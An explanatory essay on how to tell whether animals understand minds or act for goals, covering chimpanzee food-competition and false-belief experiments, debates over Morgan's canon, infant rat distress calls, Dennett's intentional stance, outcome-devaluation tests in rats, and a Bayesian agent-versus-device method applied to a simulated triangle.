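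Hoffman liked the idea of treating mind as an intervening variable, but he doubted that Whiten had answered the larger question of how we can know whether apes, monkeys and children too young to talk have a concept of other minds or only respond to behaviour. His doubt is reasonable, because an animal that only reads behaviour could also use an intermediate category, as long as it concerned something other than the rival's mind.

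### Competing for food

By the late 1990s, the evidence seemed to suggest that chimpanzees don't understand seeing, because they begged from people who couldn't see them, including people with buckets over their heads. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected the begging task was at fault. Chimpanzees mostly compete for food, so they might understand seeing but not realise they were supposed to ask a helpful human.

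In the experiment Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee could see two pieces of food and her dominant rival could see only one. Fitzpatrick's *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* describes how the animals waited in cages on opposite sides of a room, behind doors that the experimenters raised slightly so that the chimpanzees could see the room and each other. When the doors opened, the subordinates tended to go for the food that the dominant couldn't see. In a second study, published in 2001, the experimenters put a single piece of food on the subordinate's side of a barrier and varied whether the dominant watched. Subordinates went for the food more often if the dominant had not seen where it went.

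The two studies included several controls, each of which counts against a particular lower explanation:

| What the experimenters did | What the subordinates did | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had chosen | Still preferred the hidden food | She reacts to the dominant's movements after release |
| Replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one | Showed no preference for the food behind it | She likes food that is next to a barrier |
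| Swapped a dominant that had watched for one that had not | Went for the food more often | She avoids food if any dominant watched |

These results distinguish mindreading from some natural alternatives, including a general liking for places near barriers, but not from the one Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk put forward. On their account, the subordinate may follow a rule, learned or innate, that a dominant is less likely to go for food if an opaque barrier stands between it and his eyes. She can follow this rule without any idea that the dominant sees, and she will make the same choices as a mindreader.

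A later experiment requires a different rule. In 2006, Alicia Melis and colleagues let chimpanzees steal food from an experimenter in a booth with a piece of food on either side of her. The chimpanzee could reach one piece through a transparent tunnel and the other through an opaque one. From the first trial, chimpanzees preferred the opaque tunnel when the experimenter sat facing ahead, but not when she had walked away. The experimenter could see both pieces, so a rule about barriers between a competitor's eyes and the food wouldn't help the chimpanzee choose a tunnel. It would need a rule about hiding its own arm.

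Tomasello and Call think rules of behaviour explain the results poorly, because each experiment needs a new rule, few of the rules explain more than one experiment, and there is rarely any evidence that the animals have had the experience needed to learn them. If we suppose that chimpanzees understand seeing, we can explain all the results at once.

Povinelli and Vonk also appeal to economy in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003). They argue that chimpanzees undoubtedly form concepts of regularities in behaviour, but that assuming the animals interpret these in terms of mental states adds no explanatory power or economy. In 2006 they argued more fully that because nobody can observe seeing directly, a mindreader must do everything a behaviour-reader does, such as noticing the barrier and the direction of the rival's eyes, and then infer a mental state as well.

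This argument works when there is only one response. If five cues bear only on whether to grab the food, a behaviour-reader needs five links and a mindreader needs six. But if the same five cues also bear on whether to hide her reach, wait, or lead the rival away from the food, the behaviour-reader needs twenty links and the mindreader needs nine. Both must notice the same five cues, as Povinelli and Vonk say, but the mindreader doesn't have to learn separately what each cue means for each response. If she learns that a new sort of screen blocks sight, she can apply that to all four responses.

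Whether real chimpanzees are in this position depends on how many different uses they make of each cue. We can't learn this from a single experiment on grabbing food, or from many experiments that all measure the same response. In 2007, Burkart and Heschl found that marmosets behaved like Hare's chimpanzees, but called it more parsimonious to suppose that the monkeys dealt with a directed gaze without understanding visual perspective. They could conclude this because they judged parsimony by what goes on in the marmoset's mind, whereas Tomasello and Call judged it by how many experiments one idea can explain.

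### Six parameters or two

Sober tries to turn the argument over unity into a calculation. He treats the experiments of 2000 and 2001 as tests of two models. The seeing model has two parameters, the probability that the subordinate takes the food if she believes the dominant has seen it and the probability that she takes it if she believes he hasn't. The rules model has six parameters. It gives her separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present when the food arrived, and each belief has one probability for when she holds it and another for when she doesn't.

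Sober gives the direction of the results but no frequencies, so the figures below are invented. Each row has 50 trials.

| Situation | Times she takes the food | Has the dominant seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque barrier | 35 | No |
| No opaque barrier | 20 | Yes |
| Transparent barrier | 20 | Yes |
| No transparent barrier | 22 | Yes |
| Dominant absent when the food arrived | 33 | No |
| Dominant present when the food arrived | 19 | Yes |

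The rules model can match every row, while the seeing model has only two rates, 68 out of 100 for food the dominant hasn't seen and 81 out of 200 for food he has. The rules model fits slightly better, but it raises ln *L* by only about 0.3 and would need to raise it by more than 4 to justify its four extra parameters. The comparison therefore strongly favours the seeing model.

The data could have favoured the rules model. If the subordinates had taken the food 45 times with an opaque barrier and only 25 times when the dominant was absent, the rules model would have raised ln *L* by about 10. The chimpanzees would have been treating the two situations very differently even though the dominant was equally ignorant in both, and one belief about seeing couldn't account for that.

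Under the principle of conservatism, a modern relative of Morgan's canon, researchers should prefer to credit animals with thoughts about the world rather than thoughts about others' thoughts. Sober accepts that a model with only lower states is better than one that adds higher states and extra parameters without improving the fit. But he argues that if adding the higher state reduces the total number of parameters and the fit is equally good, parsimony favours the higher state. The canon does not take this into account, because it ranks the kinds of process in a model regardless of how many parameters the model has.

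Defenders of the canon may object that a mindreader also has beliefs about barriers, which the seeing model leaves out. Sober agrees that she has those beliefs but denies that the model must include a parameter for each. Animals need energy to think, but a psychological model does not need parameters for digestion.

But his count depends on the assumption that each situation always produces the relevant belief. He needs this assumption to estimate the parameters, because we can observe barriers but not beliefs. It means that the links between cues and the belief about seeing add no parameters. That is fair if we decide in advance what a creature that understood seeing would believe, but less fair if we adjust the links when the results don't fit. For example, if we add the experiments in which chimpanzees begged from people with buckets over their heads, the seeing model fits badly unless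 we suppose that chimpanzees don't realise that buckets block sight. That may be true, but supposing it should add a parameter.

A larger problem is that a sceptic can write a better rules model. Suppose the subordinate responds to whether the dominant has ever had a clear line from his eyes to the food. This one category covers all six rows and divides them exactly as seeing does. The model has two parameters, fits as well as the model that attributes thoughts about seeing, and gets the same score. Sober never claimed that his was the best rules model, but his argument can't show that chimpanzees think about seeing unless there is some reason to exclude the sceptic's model.

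The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) calls this difficulty the "logical problem", meaning that no experiment that relies on observable signs of seeing can distinguish an animal that represents seeing from one that represents only the signs. The philosopher Robert Lurz thinks animals routinely track such complicated lines of gaze as part of ordinary perception. Buckner has argued that this would be as demanding for them as mindreading. If he is right, a sceptic who explains the chimpanzee's behaviour by lines of gaze instead of mindreading doesn't make its task any easier.

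Clatterbuck doesn't think Sober's argument solves the logical problem. In 2015 she instead applied model selection to the chimpanzee's own model of other chimpanzees. A chimpanzee who learns about her rivals from a few encounters faces the same danger as a statistician with a small sample. If she learns a separate rule for every situation, some will reflect coincidences. If she groups situations by what a rival has seen, she has fewer things to estimate and may predict her rivals' behaviour better.

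This answers the charge that mindreading would be an extra step that does nothing useful. It also gives mindreading the sort of advantage that a higher faculty needs in order to evolve, according to Clatterbuck and Sober's reconstruction of Morgan. But a capacity can be useful without having evolved, and a chimpanzee who grouped situations by lines of gaze might get much the same benefit.

### Tests that could separate them

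Sober has also tried to design an experiment around the causal fork. He combines two tasks from Melis and colleagues' work, which *Snipping or Editing?* identifies as the tunnel task and a trapdoor task. If a single belief about what the experimenter can perceive guides a chimpanzee in both tasks, her two responses should tend to occur together, as drinking and lever-pressing did in the rats. If she has a separate rule for each task, there is no reason to expect this correlation.

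This is better than counting rules because separate rules and a shared belief now predict different results. But some chimpanzees might do well on both tasks because they are generally cautious or attentive. To rule this out, the experimenters would need a third task that required as much caution and attention but did not involve what anyone perceives. Even if they ruled it out, the results would favour some shared intermediate state over separate rules, and that state might not be a belief about perceiving.

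Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in 1998 that deals more directly with lines of gaze. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike from a distance except for the colour of their frames. She can see through one pair but not the other. Then she meets someone wearing one of the pairs. She can't tell from the wearer's eyes or head whether the wearer can see, and she hasn't been able to learn how people in those goggles behave. If she acts differently depending on the colour of the frames, she is presumably drawing on her own experience of seeing or not seeing through them.

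The encyclopedia cites no exact version of the goggles experiment, but it describes two experiments with similar logic. Karg and colleagues tested chimpanzees with coloured boxes in 2015, and Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner tested ravens with peepholes in 2016. Both reported positive results. These results are more informative than those of the food competitions because a rule based only on visible lines of gaze doesn't predict them.

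They still leave some room for doubt. Kristin Andrews pointed out in 2005 that an animal in the goggles experiment might learn only that it can't do certain things when one pair is around, and expect the same of others. This is a real alternative, though it involves more than a rule linking a rival's posture to his behaviour, since the animal has to apply what it learned about itself to another. Experimenters could test it by checking whether the animal expects the wearer to fail only at things that require sight. If it also expected the wearer not to hear a noise, Andrews's explanation would look better.

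### Where the man will look

Most of these experiments concern what another animal sees or knows. Since 1978 philosophers have urged psychologists to test for false beliefs instead. If a chimpanzee and her rival both know where the food is, she can use her own knowledge to predict where he will go, without considering his. If he has a false belief about where it is, her own knowledge leads to the wrong prediction.

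Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested this with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in 2016. Since apes can't say what they expect, the experimenters recorded where the apes looked while watching films. In one film, somebody in a gorilla costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man leaves to fetch a long pole. In some versions, the gorilla switches haystacks while he is away and then leaves. The experimenters recorded which haystack the apes looked at when the man returned, before he struck. He should believe that the gorilla is where he last saw it, although the apes have watched it move and then leave. A second film used a stone and two boxes.

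When the experimenters pooled the data from the two films, the apes showed a statistically significant tendency to look where the man falsely believed the gorilla or the stone was. This counts against the idea that apes expect others to act on what the apes themselves know. They weren't just looking at the gorilla either, because it had gone by the end. But the result also fits a rule that people search for something where they last saw it clearly. An ape following this rule would keep track of where the man had looked, but wouldn't need a concept of belief.

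Heyes offers a different kind of lower explanation. She accepts that apes can accurately anticipate what someone with a false belief will do, but attributes this to "submentalizing", general processes such as attention and memory that happen to produce the right prediction. In the haystack film, some movement or contrast on the screen might draw the apes' eyes to the correct haystack. This explanation can be easier to test than a rule about gaze, because experimenters can keep the movements and colours but replace the man with an object that nobody would expect to have beliefs. Heyes's explanation gains support if the apes still look at the same place, and loses some if they don't.

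Krupenye and colleagues copied the logic of studies in which two-year-olds look towards the place where someone with a false belief will search. It would therefore be inconsistent to credit the children with mindreading because of where they look but deny it to the apes. But researchers have had trouble replicating several of those studies of children, which is a reason for caution about both. According to the encyclopedia, fairly simple artificial neural networks have also passed some non-verbal tests of false belief. If they did so without a concept of belief, passing such a test can't by itself show that an ape has one.

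Researchers disagree about how seriously to take these remaining possibilities. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes a field in trouble, in which many enthusiasts have become sceptical, methods have narrowed and it is no longer clear what researchers are looking for. *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (Halina, 2015) argues that the existing data support mindreading and do not support the behaviour-reading and submentalizing alternatives. This objection has some force against rules that a critic invents for one experiment at a time, since nobody has shown that the apes had the chance to learn them. It has less force against a general sensitivity to lines of gaze, because most experiments that support an understanding of seeing support that sensitivity equally well.

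## Does a mechanical explanation rule out an explanation in terms of agency?

Psychologists who deny that chimpanzees understand seeing still think that chimpanzees perceive, remember and want things. Other deflationary explanations leave out the mind and refer only to reflexes, chemicals or nerves. Morgan's canon doesn't favour these, because even instinct, the lowest step on his scale, was mental. But according to Kimler's *Reading Morgan's Canon* (2000), the canon came to look like a demand to remove mental qualities from psychology "in the name of parsimony and rigor".

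### Adding a step below instinct

The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson sees "nothing incoherent" in extending the canon so that it also favours non-mental faculties over mental ones. The extension is natural in some ways. If we should prefer to explain behaviour by instinct rather than reason, it seems consistent to prefer reflex to instinct as well. Romanes, whose discussion of instinct and reason was Morgan's starting point, distinguished instinct from reflex by saying that instinct involves some consciousness, so reflex already had a place just below the scale of mental faculties. Morgan himself accepted a non-mental explanation of how paramecia gather.

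Allen-Hermanson defends only the coherence of the extended canon. In *Morgan's Canon Revisited* (2005), he concludes that neither the original canon nor any of its recent reinterpretations is useful to people who study animal minds. He also finds an early form of supervenience in Morgan. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. For example, two paintings can't differ in beauty if they are alike in every brushstroke. Many philosophers think that mental facts supervene on physical facts. If they are right, something physical is going on whenever an animal thinks, which is a problem for the extended canon.

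### Going out to work

Steward illustrates the problem with the extended canon using the example of people who leave home each morning to earn money. We normally explain their leaving by that intention. A physiologist could also describe how activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, makes their legs move, and how habit guides their hands to the door handle without their looking. If we should always prefer a non-mental explanation when there is one, we should stop citing the intention. The same goes for everything else people do on purpose, so the extended canon would rule out human psychology along with animal psychology.

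Nobody can yet give the physiological explanation in full, but that does little to defend the extended canon. It would be strange if we could explain people's behaviour by their intentions only until neuroscience improved.

Steward thinks this argument is too quick, because the two explanations may explain different things. A woman's intention to earn money explains why she went to work, while activity in her motor cortex explains why her legs moved as they did. If she had cycled, her legs would have moved differently, but she would still have gone to work to earn money. We can accept both explanations because there is an action to explain as well as a set of movements.

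It is often disputed whether an animal is performing an action at all. Steward's example is a male Australian jewel beetle that behaves towards a beer bottle as if it were a female. He may be trying to mate with the bottle because he mistakes it for a female. Or features of the bottle may trigger his movements mechanically, without his trying to do anything. Morgan's rule is about how to interpret "an action", as if we could agree on what the beetle did before asking which process produced it. But if we say that he was trying to mate, we have already answered part of that question.

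Steward concludes that we can't describe the behaviour in an entirely neutral way. That may be too strong, since both sides could agree that the beetle climbed onto the bottle and stayed there for ten minutes. But if we explain only what both sides agree on, we can always explain it mechanically. We could describe a woman's journey to work just as neutrally, as a sequence of steps and turns, and that would leave out her intention too.

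A defender of the extended canon can appeal to Morgan's clause about independent evidence. We have plenty of evidence that people have intentions, and perhaps enough for dogs and primates, but Steward doubts that we have it for the beetle. The canon would then only break ties, when all the evidence leaves a mental and a non-mental explanation equally good. Steward answers that such ties are likely to be extremely rare, and that we should remain agnostic when they occur. If she is right about how rare they are, the tie-breaking rule would do little harm but would rarely apply.

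### Two kinds of mechanical explanation

The extended canon is tempting partly because people confuse two claims about mechanisms. One is that a mechanism implements the mental process, meaning that it is how the animal carries it out. The other is that a different, less capable mechanism produces the behaviour, so we do not need the mental process to explain it.

A physiologist could have traced the nerves and muscles that moved Clever Hans's hoof, but this would not have shown whether he could add, because a horse that could add would need nerves and muscles too. Pfungst found that Hans was watching for his questioner to straighten up. A horse can do that without knowing any arithmetic, so Pfungst's explanation did compete with von Osten's view that Hans could do arithmetic.

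Mechanisms that amount to agency and mechanisms that don't may both consist of nothing but cells and chemicals, so we have to distinguish them by what they can do, not by whether we describe them in mental words. Suppose that biologists traced the whole circuit from a male jewel beetle's eyes to his legs. If the circuit started the same fixed movements whenever anything brown and shiny came into view, we would have a good reason to deny that he was trying to mate. If it combined sight, smell and touch, kept track of failed attempts and adjusted his movements accordingly, it might be how he tries to mate. Finding a circuit doesn't by itself favour either view, because everybody expected there to be one.

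A more radical argument is that even an implementing mechanism makes the mind redundant. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if physical events are enough to cause a movement, mental events play no part in causing it unless they are themselves physical. One can reply that mental events are physical or, as Steward does, that the two explanations concern different things. But if the argument is sound, it applies to people as well as beetles, so it can't justify crediting people with agency while denying it to other animals.

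### The calls of infant rats

The research on infant rats that Steward criticises involves both kinds of claim. In *Distress Vocalizations in Infant Rats*, Blumberg, Sokoloff and colleagues (2000) asked whether a pup's ultrasonic call is more like a cry or a cough. They proposed that the call is a by-product of a reflex that pushes blood back to a slowed heart. In this reflex, the pup tightens its abdomen as it breathes out and narrows its larynx to build up pressure, and the air passing through the larynx makes the sound.

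On this view, a pup doesn't call in order to summon its mother, just as a child doesn't sneeze in order to ask for a tissue. The sound brings the mother, who carries the pup back to the nest, but it could do this without being a cry for help.

To test the hypothesis, Blumberg and colleagues threaded a fine tube through the jugular vein of each of five 15-day-old pups to within a millimetre of the heart. They let the pups recover for at least 45 minutes, then injected them with clonidine, the drug that slows the heart. All five called, and the pressure in the vein rose as they called. In one pup's record, viewed close up, each sound began just after the pressure started to rise and stopped just before it fell. Over ten minutes of recording from each pup, the average pressure was significantly higher during calls than between them. Sometimes the pressure rose without any sound, as one would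 expect if the sound is only a by-product.

We can learn a good deal from these results about how pups make the sound, but less about why. A pup crying from distress would also have to force air through its larynx, and that might raise the pressure in its veins too. The reflex competes with distress as an explanation only if poor blood flow triggers the calls. The experiment didn't test this separately, because clonidine might have made the pups call in some other way. Blumberg and colleagues also inferred from pressure measurements that more blood was returning to the heart.

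They admitted they couldn't rule out an emotional state that causes or accompanies the calls. But they said the name "distress call" assumes an emotional component that is "not necessary to explain its occurrence". Steward grants that the experiment makes their hypothesis somewhat more likely, but concludes that we should remain agnostic. Their admission brings them closer to agnosticism than her criticism suggests.

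Even if the reflex caused some of the calls, that would not show that the pups were calm. In an invented case, half of isolated pups are distressed and half have poor blood flow, independently of each other, and a pup calls if it has either condition. Three quarters of the pups will then call, and two thirds of those will be distressed. Suppose we find that one of the calling pups has poor blood flow. The probability that it is distressed falls from 67% to 50%, the same as before we heard the call. The call is then no longer evidence of distress, but we have no evidence that the pup is calm either. If distress instead caused calls by setting off the reflex, and pups never called without the reflex, finding the reflex in a calling pup wouldn't lower the probability of distress.

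*Decreased venous return is neither sufficient nor necessary to elicit ultrasonic vocalizations* (2003) reports a later, direct test of the trigger. The experimenters reduced the return of blood to the heart in pups that were still in their home cage, either with a drug that widens the blood vessels or by withdrawing blood. Neither method made the pups call. The experimenters also increased the return of blood in isolated pups that were already calling, by infusing blood or a sugar solution, and the pups went on calling at the same rate. This is strong evidence against the claim that all pup calls are by-products of a reflex set off by poor blood flow.

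A rat pup's ultrasonic calls aren't strong evidence of distress, since they could have some other bodily cause. The 2021 review *Ultrasonic Vocalizations Emission across Development in Rats* reports that pups less than a week old call very little when isolated at nest temperature, so at that age they may mostly be reacting to cold. But pups also call after mild foot shocks, and drugs that raise or lower anxiety change how much they call.

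The drug evidence is mixed. In *Inhibition of Ultrasonic Vocalizations by Beta-Adrenoceptor Agonists* (2005), Blumberg, Johnson and Middlemis-Brown confirmed that norepinephrine, which can increase anxiety, makes isolated pups call less. They thought this hard to reconcile with the view that the calls express anxiety. It is some evidence against that view, but norepinephrine also acts on the heart and blood vessels, so it may not reduce calling by changing the pup's emotions. According to the review, the exact states behind the calls are still unclear, which supports Steward's agnosticism better than either side's original confidence.

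### Earning the intentional stance

Blumberg's objection to anthropomorphism applies to more than rats. In *Anthropomorphism and Evidence* (2007), he asks for proof that scientists who imagine themselves in an animal's place predict its behaviour better than scientists who don't. He suspects we hear about their successes and forget their failures, as people do with dreams that seem to foretell the future.

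He tests his readers by asking how a mother rat, who has to leave her burrow to find water, could make fewer trips and so reduce her exposure to predators. Few people who imagined being a rat would think of her solution, which is to lick up her pups' urine and recover some of the water she lost in feeding them.

Daniel Dennett also judges talk of animal minds by how well it helps us predict and explain, but he is more hopeful about the result. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly on them. Most of us would predict a chess program's next move this way, by asking which move would help it win, because tracing the currents in its chips would take far too long. Dennett applied these ideas to animal behaviour in a 1983 article, which Steward counts among the powerful criticisms of Morgan's canon.

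According to Steward, Dennett asks whether the intentional stance is useful across a wide range of a creature's behaviour. The jewel beetle's encounter with one bottle can't settle this. If "he thinks it's a female" predicts only that he will climb onto brown, shiny things, we gain nothing by saying it. It would be more useful if it also predicted how he will respond to an approaching rival and to a bottle that smells wrong.

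Dennett's test also avoids the main fault of the extended canon. A chess program is entirely mechanical, but the intentional stance still helps us predict its moves, so discovering a mechanism is no reason to give up the stance. His test can accommodate the mother rat too. We need only suppose that she needs water and avoids danger, not that she shares our tastes, for licking her pups to make sense. Blumberg could fairly reply that it is easy to make sense of behaviour we already know about. To justify the stance, someone would have to use it to predict things that nobody had yet seen.

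A critic may also object that a useful way of predicting behaviour needn't be a true account of what causes it. We can predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win, though it may have nothing inside it that we would call a desire. Dennett answers that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Anyone who finds that hard to accept will also want evidence about what is going on inside the animal.

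### Competence without comprehension

Dennett sounds much more like Morgan in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. If we can explain an animal's competence without supposing that it comprehends what it is doing, he writes, "don't indulge in extravagant anthropomorphism". Competence here is the ability to do something well, and comprehension is understanding why it works. He concludes that only humans genuinely comprehend.

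The new rule doesn't contradict the intentional stance. A bird that pretends to have a broken wing leads a fox away from her chicks, and we can predict her behaviour by treating her as wanting to protect them. She needn't understand why the trick works. There is a reason for her behaviour, but she may act on it because of natural selection. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales" because they exist without anyone having thought of them.

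The two differ in where they place the burden of proof. Under the intentional stance, we credit an animal with beliefs and desires when this helps us, whereas under the 2017 rule we credit it with comprehension only when we have to. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, notes that Dennett has long pointed out that hardly any single behaviour requires sophisticated thought. A simple process can produce almost any behaviour, given the right experience and inborn structure. So if we apply the rule to one behaviour at a time, we will hardly ever find comprehension, even in people.

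Dennett therefore needs some other reason to think that people comprehend and animals don't. Clatterbuck argues that his rule, like every rule of this kind, depends on strong assumptions about what kinds of mind exist and how they evolved. Dennett distinguishes four kinds of creature:

| Kind of creature | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behave in ways fixed by natural selection |
| Skinnerian | Learn by trial and error |
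| Popperian | Try out actions in an internal model before acting |
| Gregorian | Think about its own models and choose between them |

Clatterbuck thinks Dennett is probably right that only humans are fully Gregorian. Dennett attributes the difference to words, which spread from brain to brain much as viruses do. In his account, the words that lasted were often useful to their users. A child who keeps hearing "hammer" when hammers are around starts to notice what those situations have in common, and so discovers new things to do. Over time, words and brains adapted to each other, and people became able to think about their own thinking.

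Clatterbuck's main objection concerns what our ancestors needed before words could give them comprehension. To learn a word, someone must already be able to pick out whatever the word refers to. This is easy for a hammer, but on one prominent view, humans are special because we can attach words to abstract relations that other primates can't represent. If our ancestors could already comprehend such relations before they had words, then Popperian creatures can comprehend, and we should credit some animals with comprehension. If they couldn't, it is unclear how words could have given them the ability. Clatterbuck points out that this problem led Morgan to give up his early view that abstract thought comes from language. By 1894 he had decided that a grasp of relations must have come first.

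She also asks why words didn't transform any other species. Dogs and some captive bonobos hear human language all day but don't seem to use it as we do. Dennett can answer that our ancestors were already unusually cooperative and good at imitating one another. But if that cooperation depended on understanding other people, he would be assuming some of the comprehension he wants to attribute to words.

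Dennett might reply that comprehension comes in degrees. Perhaps our ancestors could grasp a few simple relations, and words helped them to grasp many more. Clatterbuck mentions evidence that learning symbols helps some animals to reason better about relations, which fits this picture. But allowing degrees of comprehension would make his rule harder to apply, because we would have to ask how much an animal comprehends of what it is doing, and not just whether it does. An animal that understood only some of its reasons would be neither merely competent nor fully comprehending, and the 2017 rule doesn't cover that case.

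## What evidence would show that an animal or a machine acts for a goal?

Morgan's dog Tony may have lifted the latch in order to reach the road even if he didn't understand how it worked. Behaviour is goal-directed in this sense if it depends on what the animal expects it to bring about and on how much the animal values that outcome. The animal needn't know why the behaviour works, so it can have goals without what Dennett calls comprehension.

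Morgan couldn't have learned from watching Tony go out whether the dog lifted the latch to get to the road, because a dog that lifted it out of habit would have ended up there too. Suppose something had frightened Tony in the road while he was out on a lead. If he lifted the latch to get there, he should have been less keen to lift it the next day, but if the sight of the latch merely set off a habit, he should have lifted it as usual, at least until he had got out and been frightened again.

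### Spoiling the food

Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, carried it out with hungry rats in three stages:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food that didn't depend on pressing.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters paired one of the foods with illness until the rats disliked it. For half the rats this was the food they had pressed for, and for the other half it was the free food.
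3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

If pressing is a habit, the rat presses because the food has strengthened a link between the lever and the movement, not because it expects food. Disliking the food should then make no difference until the rat presses, gets the food and finds it nasty, so the experimenters gave no food in the last stage. If pressing is goal-directed, the rat expects a food it no longer wants and should press less from the start of that stage.

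In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats that had developed an aversion to the food they earned by pressing a lever pressed less than rats that had developed an aversion to food they were given for free. The second group was a control for other effects of illness, which might have left the rats sluggish or wary. Both groups had been ill after eating, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong.

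The chaining model that Lind used for the ravens can't explain this, because in that model an action's value changes only when the animal performs the action. Suppose training has given pressing a value of 5. Illness reduces the value of the food, but the value of pressing stays at 5 because the rat hasn't pressed since. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first three presses that produce nothing lower that value to 4, 3.2 and then 2.56, whichever food the rat now dislikes. The model predicts that both groups will press equally.

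A richer associative explanation that does better is that the lever may remind the rat of the food, so a rat that finds the food disgusting avoids the lever without expecting pressing to do anything. Experimenters can test this with a single pole that the rat pushes left for one food and right for another. The pole should remind the rat of both foods, so if the rat avoids only the direction that earned the food it now finds disgusting, it must connect that movement with that food.

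Both processes may operate in the same animal. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Some rats were injected with something that made them ill immediately after they had the sugar, and others six hours later. The next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the action closest to the sugar but just as much of the earlier one. In a second experiment, rats reduced the earlier action only if they had tasted the sugar again since the injection. Balleine and colleagues think a process like the reminder controls actions close to the reward, while actions further away depend on what the rat has learned from experience about the sugar's current value.

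### Practice

A rat that has pressed a lever many times may keep pressing out of habit, even for food it no longer wants. Animal experiments have often found that training produces such habits, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. But extra training doesn't always have this effect. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules that delivered food after a certain number of presses, and the rats' pressing seemed to become more goal-directed with training.

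Habits have also been hard to produce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures, including attempts to repeat an experiment in which people pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos. Some trained for one day and others for three, and then they ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the original experiment, longer training made people less sensitive to this change in how much they wanted the snack, but the replications did not find this effect.

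Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that when an animal or a person keeps responding, experimenters can mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if they haven't reduced the value of the outcome enough. For example, someone who has eaten a few Fritos may press for more because she still wants them.

The test therefore shows what controls a particular action at a particular stage of training. The same rat could press a lever for a goal in its first week and out of habit in its sixth, so one failed test is poor evidence that rats have no goals.

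### Evidence instead of a default

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, hold that explaining an animal's action by beliefs and desires requires experimental evidence that the animal acted on a belief about what the action would do and a desire for the result. Their test can favour either the higher or the lower explanation, although the demand for evidence sounds like the restraining version of Morgan's canon. The results with the rats supported the higher explanation, by beliefs and desires.

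A pigeon had learned that a small light signalled food, and it pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The light was no longer a good signal, so the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking and lost the food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal might persist in such a situation because it still gets food often enough to believe that its behaviour works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that getting food by *not* pecking made the pigeon peck again. That would be a strange response from a bird that pecked in order to get food. The result is good evidence that this pecking wasn't aimed at getting food, though it doesn't show that pigeons never act for goals.

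Heyes and Dickinson accept that an animal can fail their test even if it is pursuing a goal. In earlier experiments, switching rats from hunger to thirst changed what they worked for only if they had previously consumed both the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could have expected all thirsty rats to work harder for the sugar solution than hungry ones, and wrongly concluded that those that didn't were not pursuing a goal.

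Heyes and Dickinson also explain that the tests have to be rather artificial, because natural selection can make automatic behaviour look sensible wherever the animal normally lives. To find out whether the animal itself is responding to the consequences of its behaviour, experimenters need to test it where that behaviour no longer brings the usual result.

None of this settles whether the animal is conscious. A rat that must taste the sugar again may be finding out how it feels about sugar. But a programmer could write a program that updates its record of a food's value only when it next samples the food. The program would pass the same test, and few people would suppose that it felt disgust.

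### Agents and devices

We can't put a program off its food, so researchers have looked for more general criteria. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a system as a device if they give a rule linking its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent if they give a goal and suppose that it usually does whatever best achieves that goal. If both descriptions start out equally probable,

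P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Here *G* is the probability of the behaviour given the agent hypotheses taken together, and *D* is its probability given the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In an invented example, a triangle already moving right takes three more steps right, meets a wall and takes three steps up. Each step is the single best move for reaching the red balloon and a bad move for reaching any other balloon.

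A device's next move depends on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. In each new situation, we give each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. Once the triangle has made a move in that situation, we give the same move a probability of 2/5 the next time, and 3/6 after it has made the move twice. The three steps right have a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6, or 1/20. The turn at the wall has a probability of 1/4, and the last two steps up have a probability of 1/4 × 2/5, or 1/10. Multiplying these gives a *D* of 1/800.

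An agent may make mistakes, and we don't know how often. If we average over all possible error rates, the probability that all six moves are the best ones is 1/7. We also don't know which of the four balloons it wants, so *G* is about 1/4 × 1/7, or 1/28. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 97%.

Orseau and colleagues' own examples came out as follows, with the odds worked out from their figures:

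| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Random movement counts as a device partly because the method offers no third option. The verdict can also depend on which kinds of agent we consider. In another case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted much better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description fitted much better if they could occasionally switch goals.

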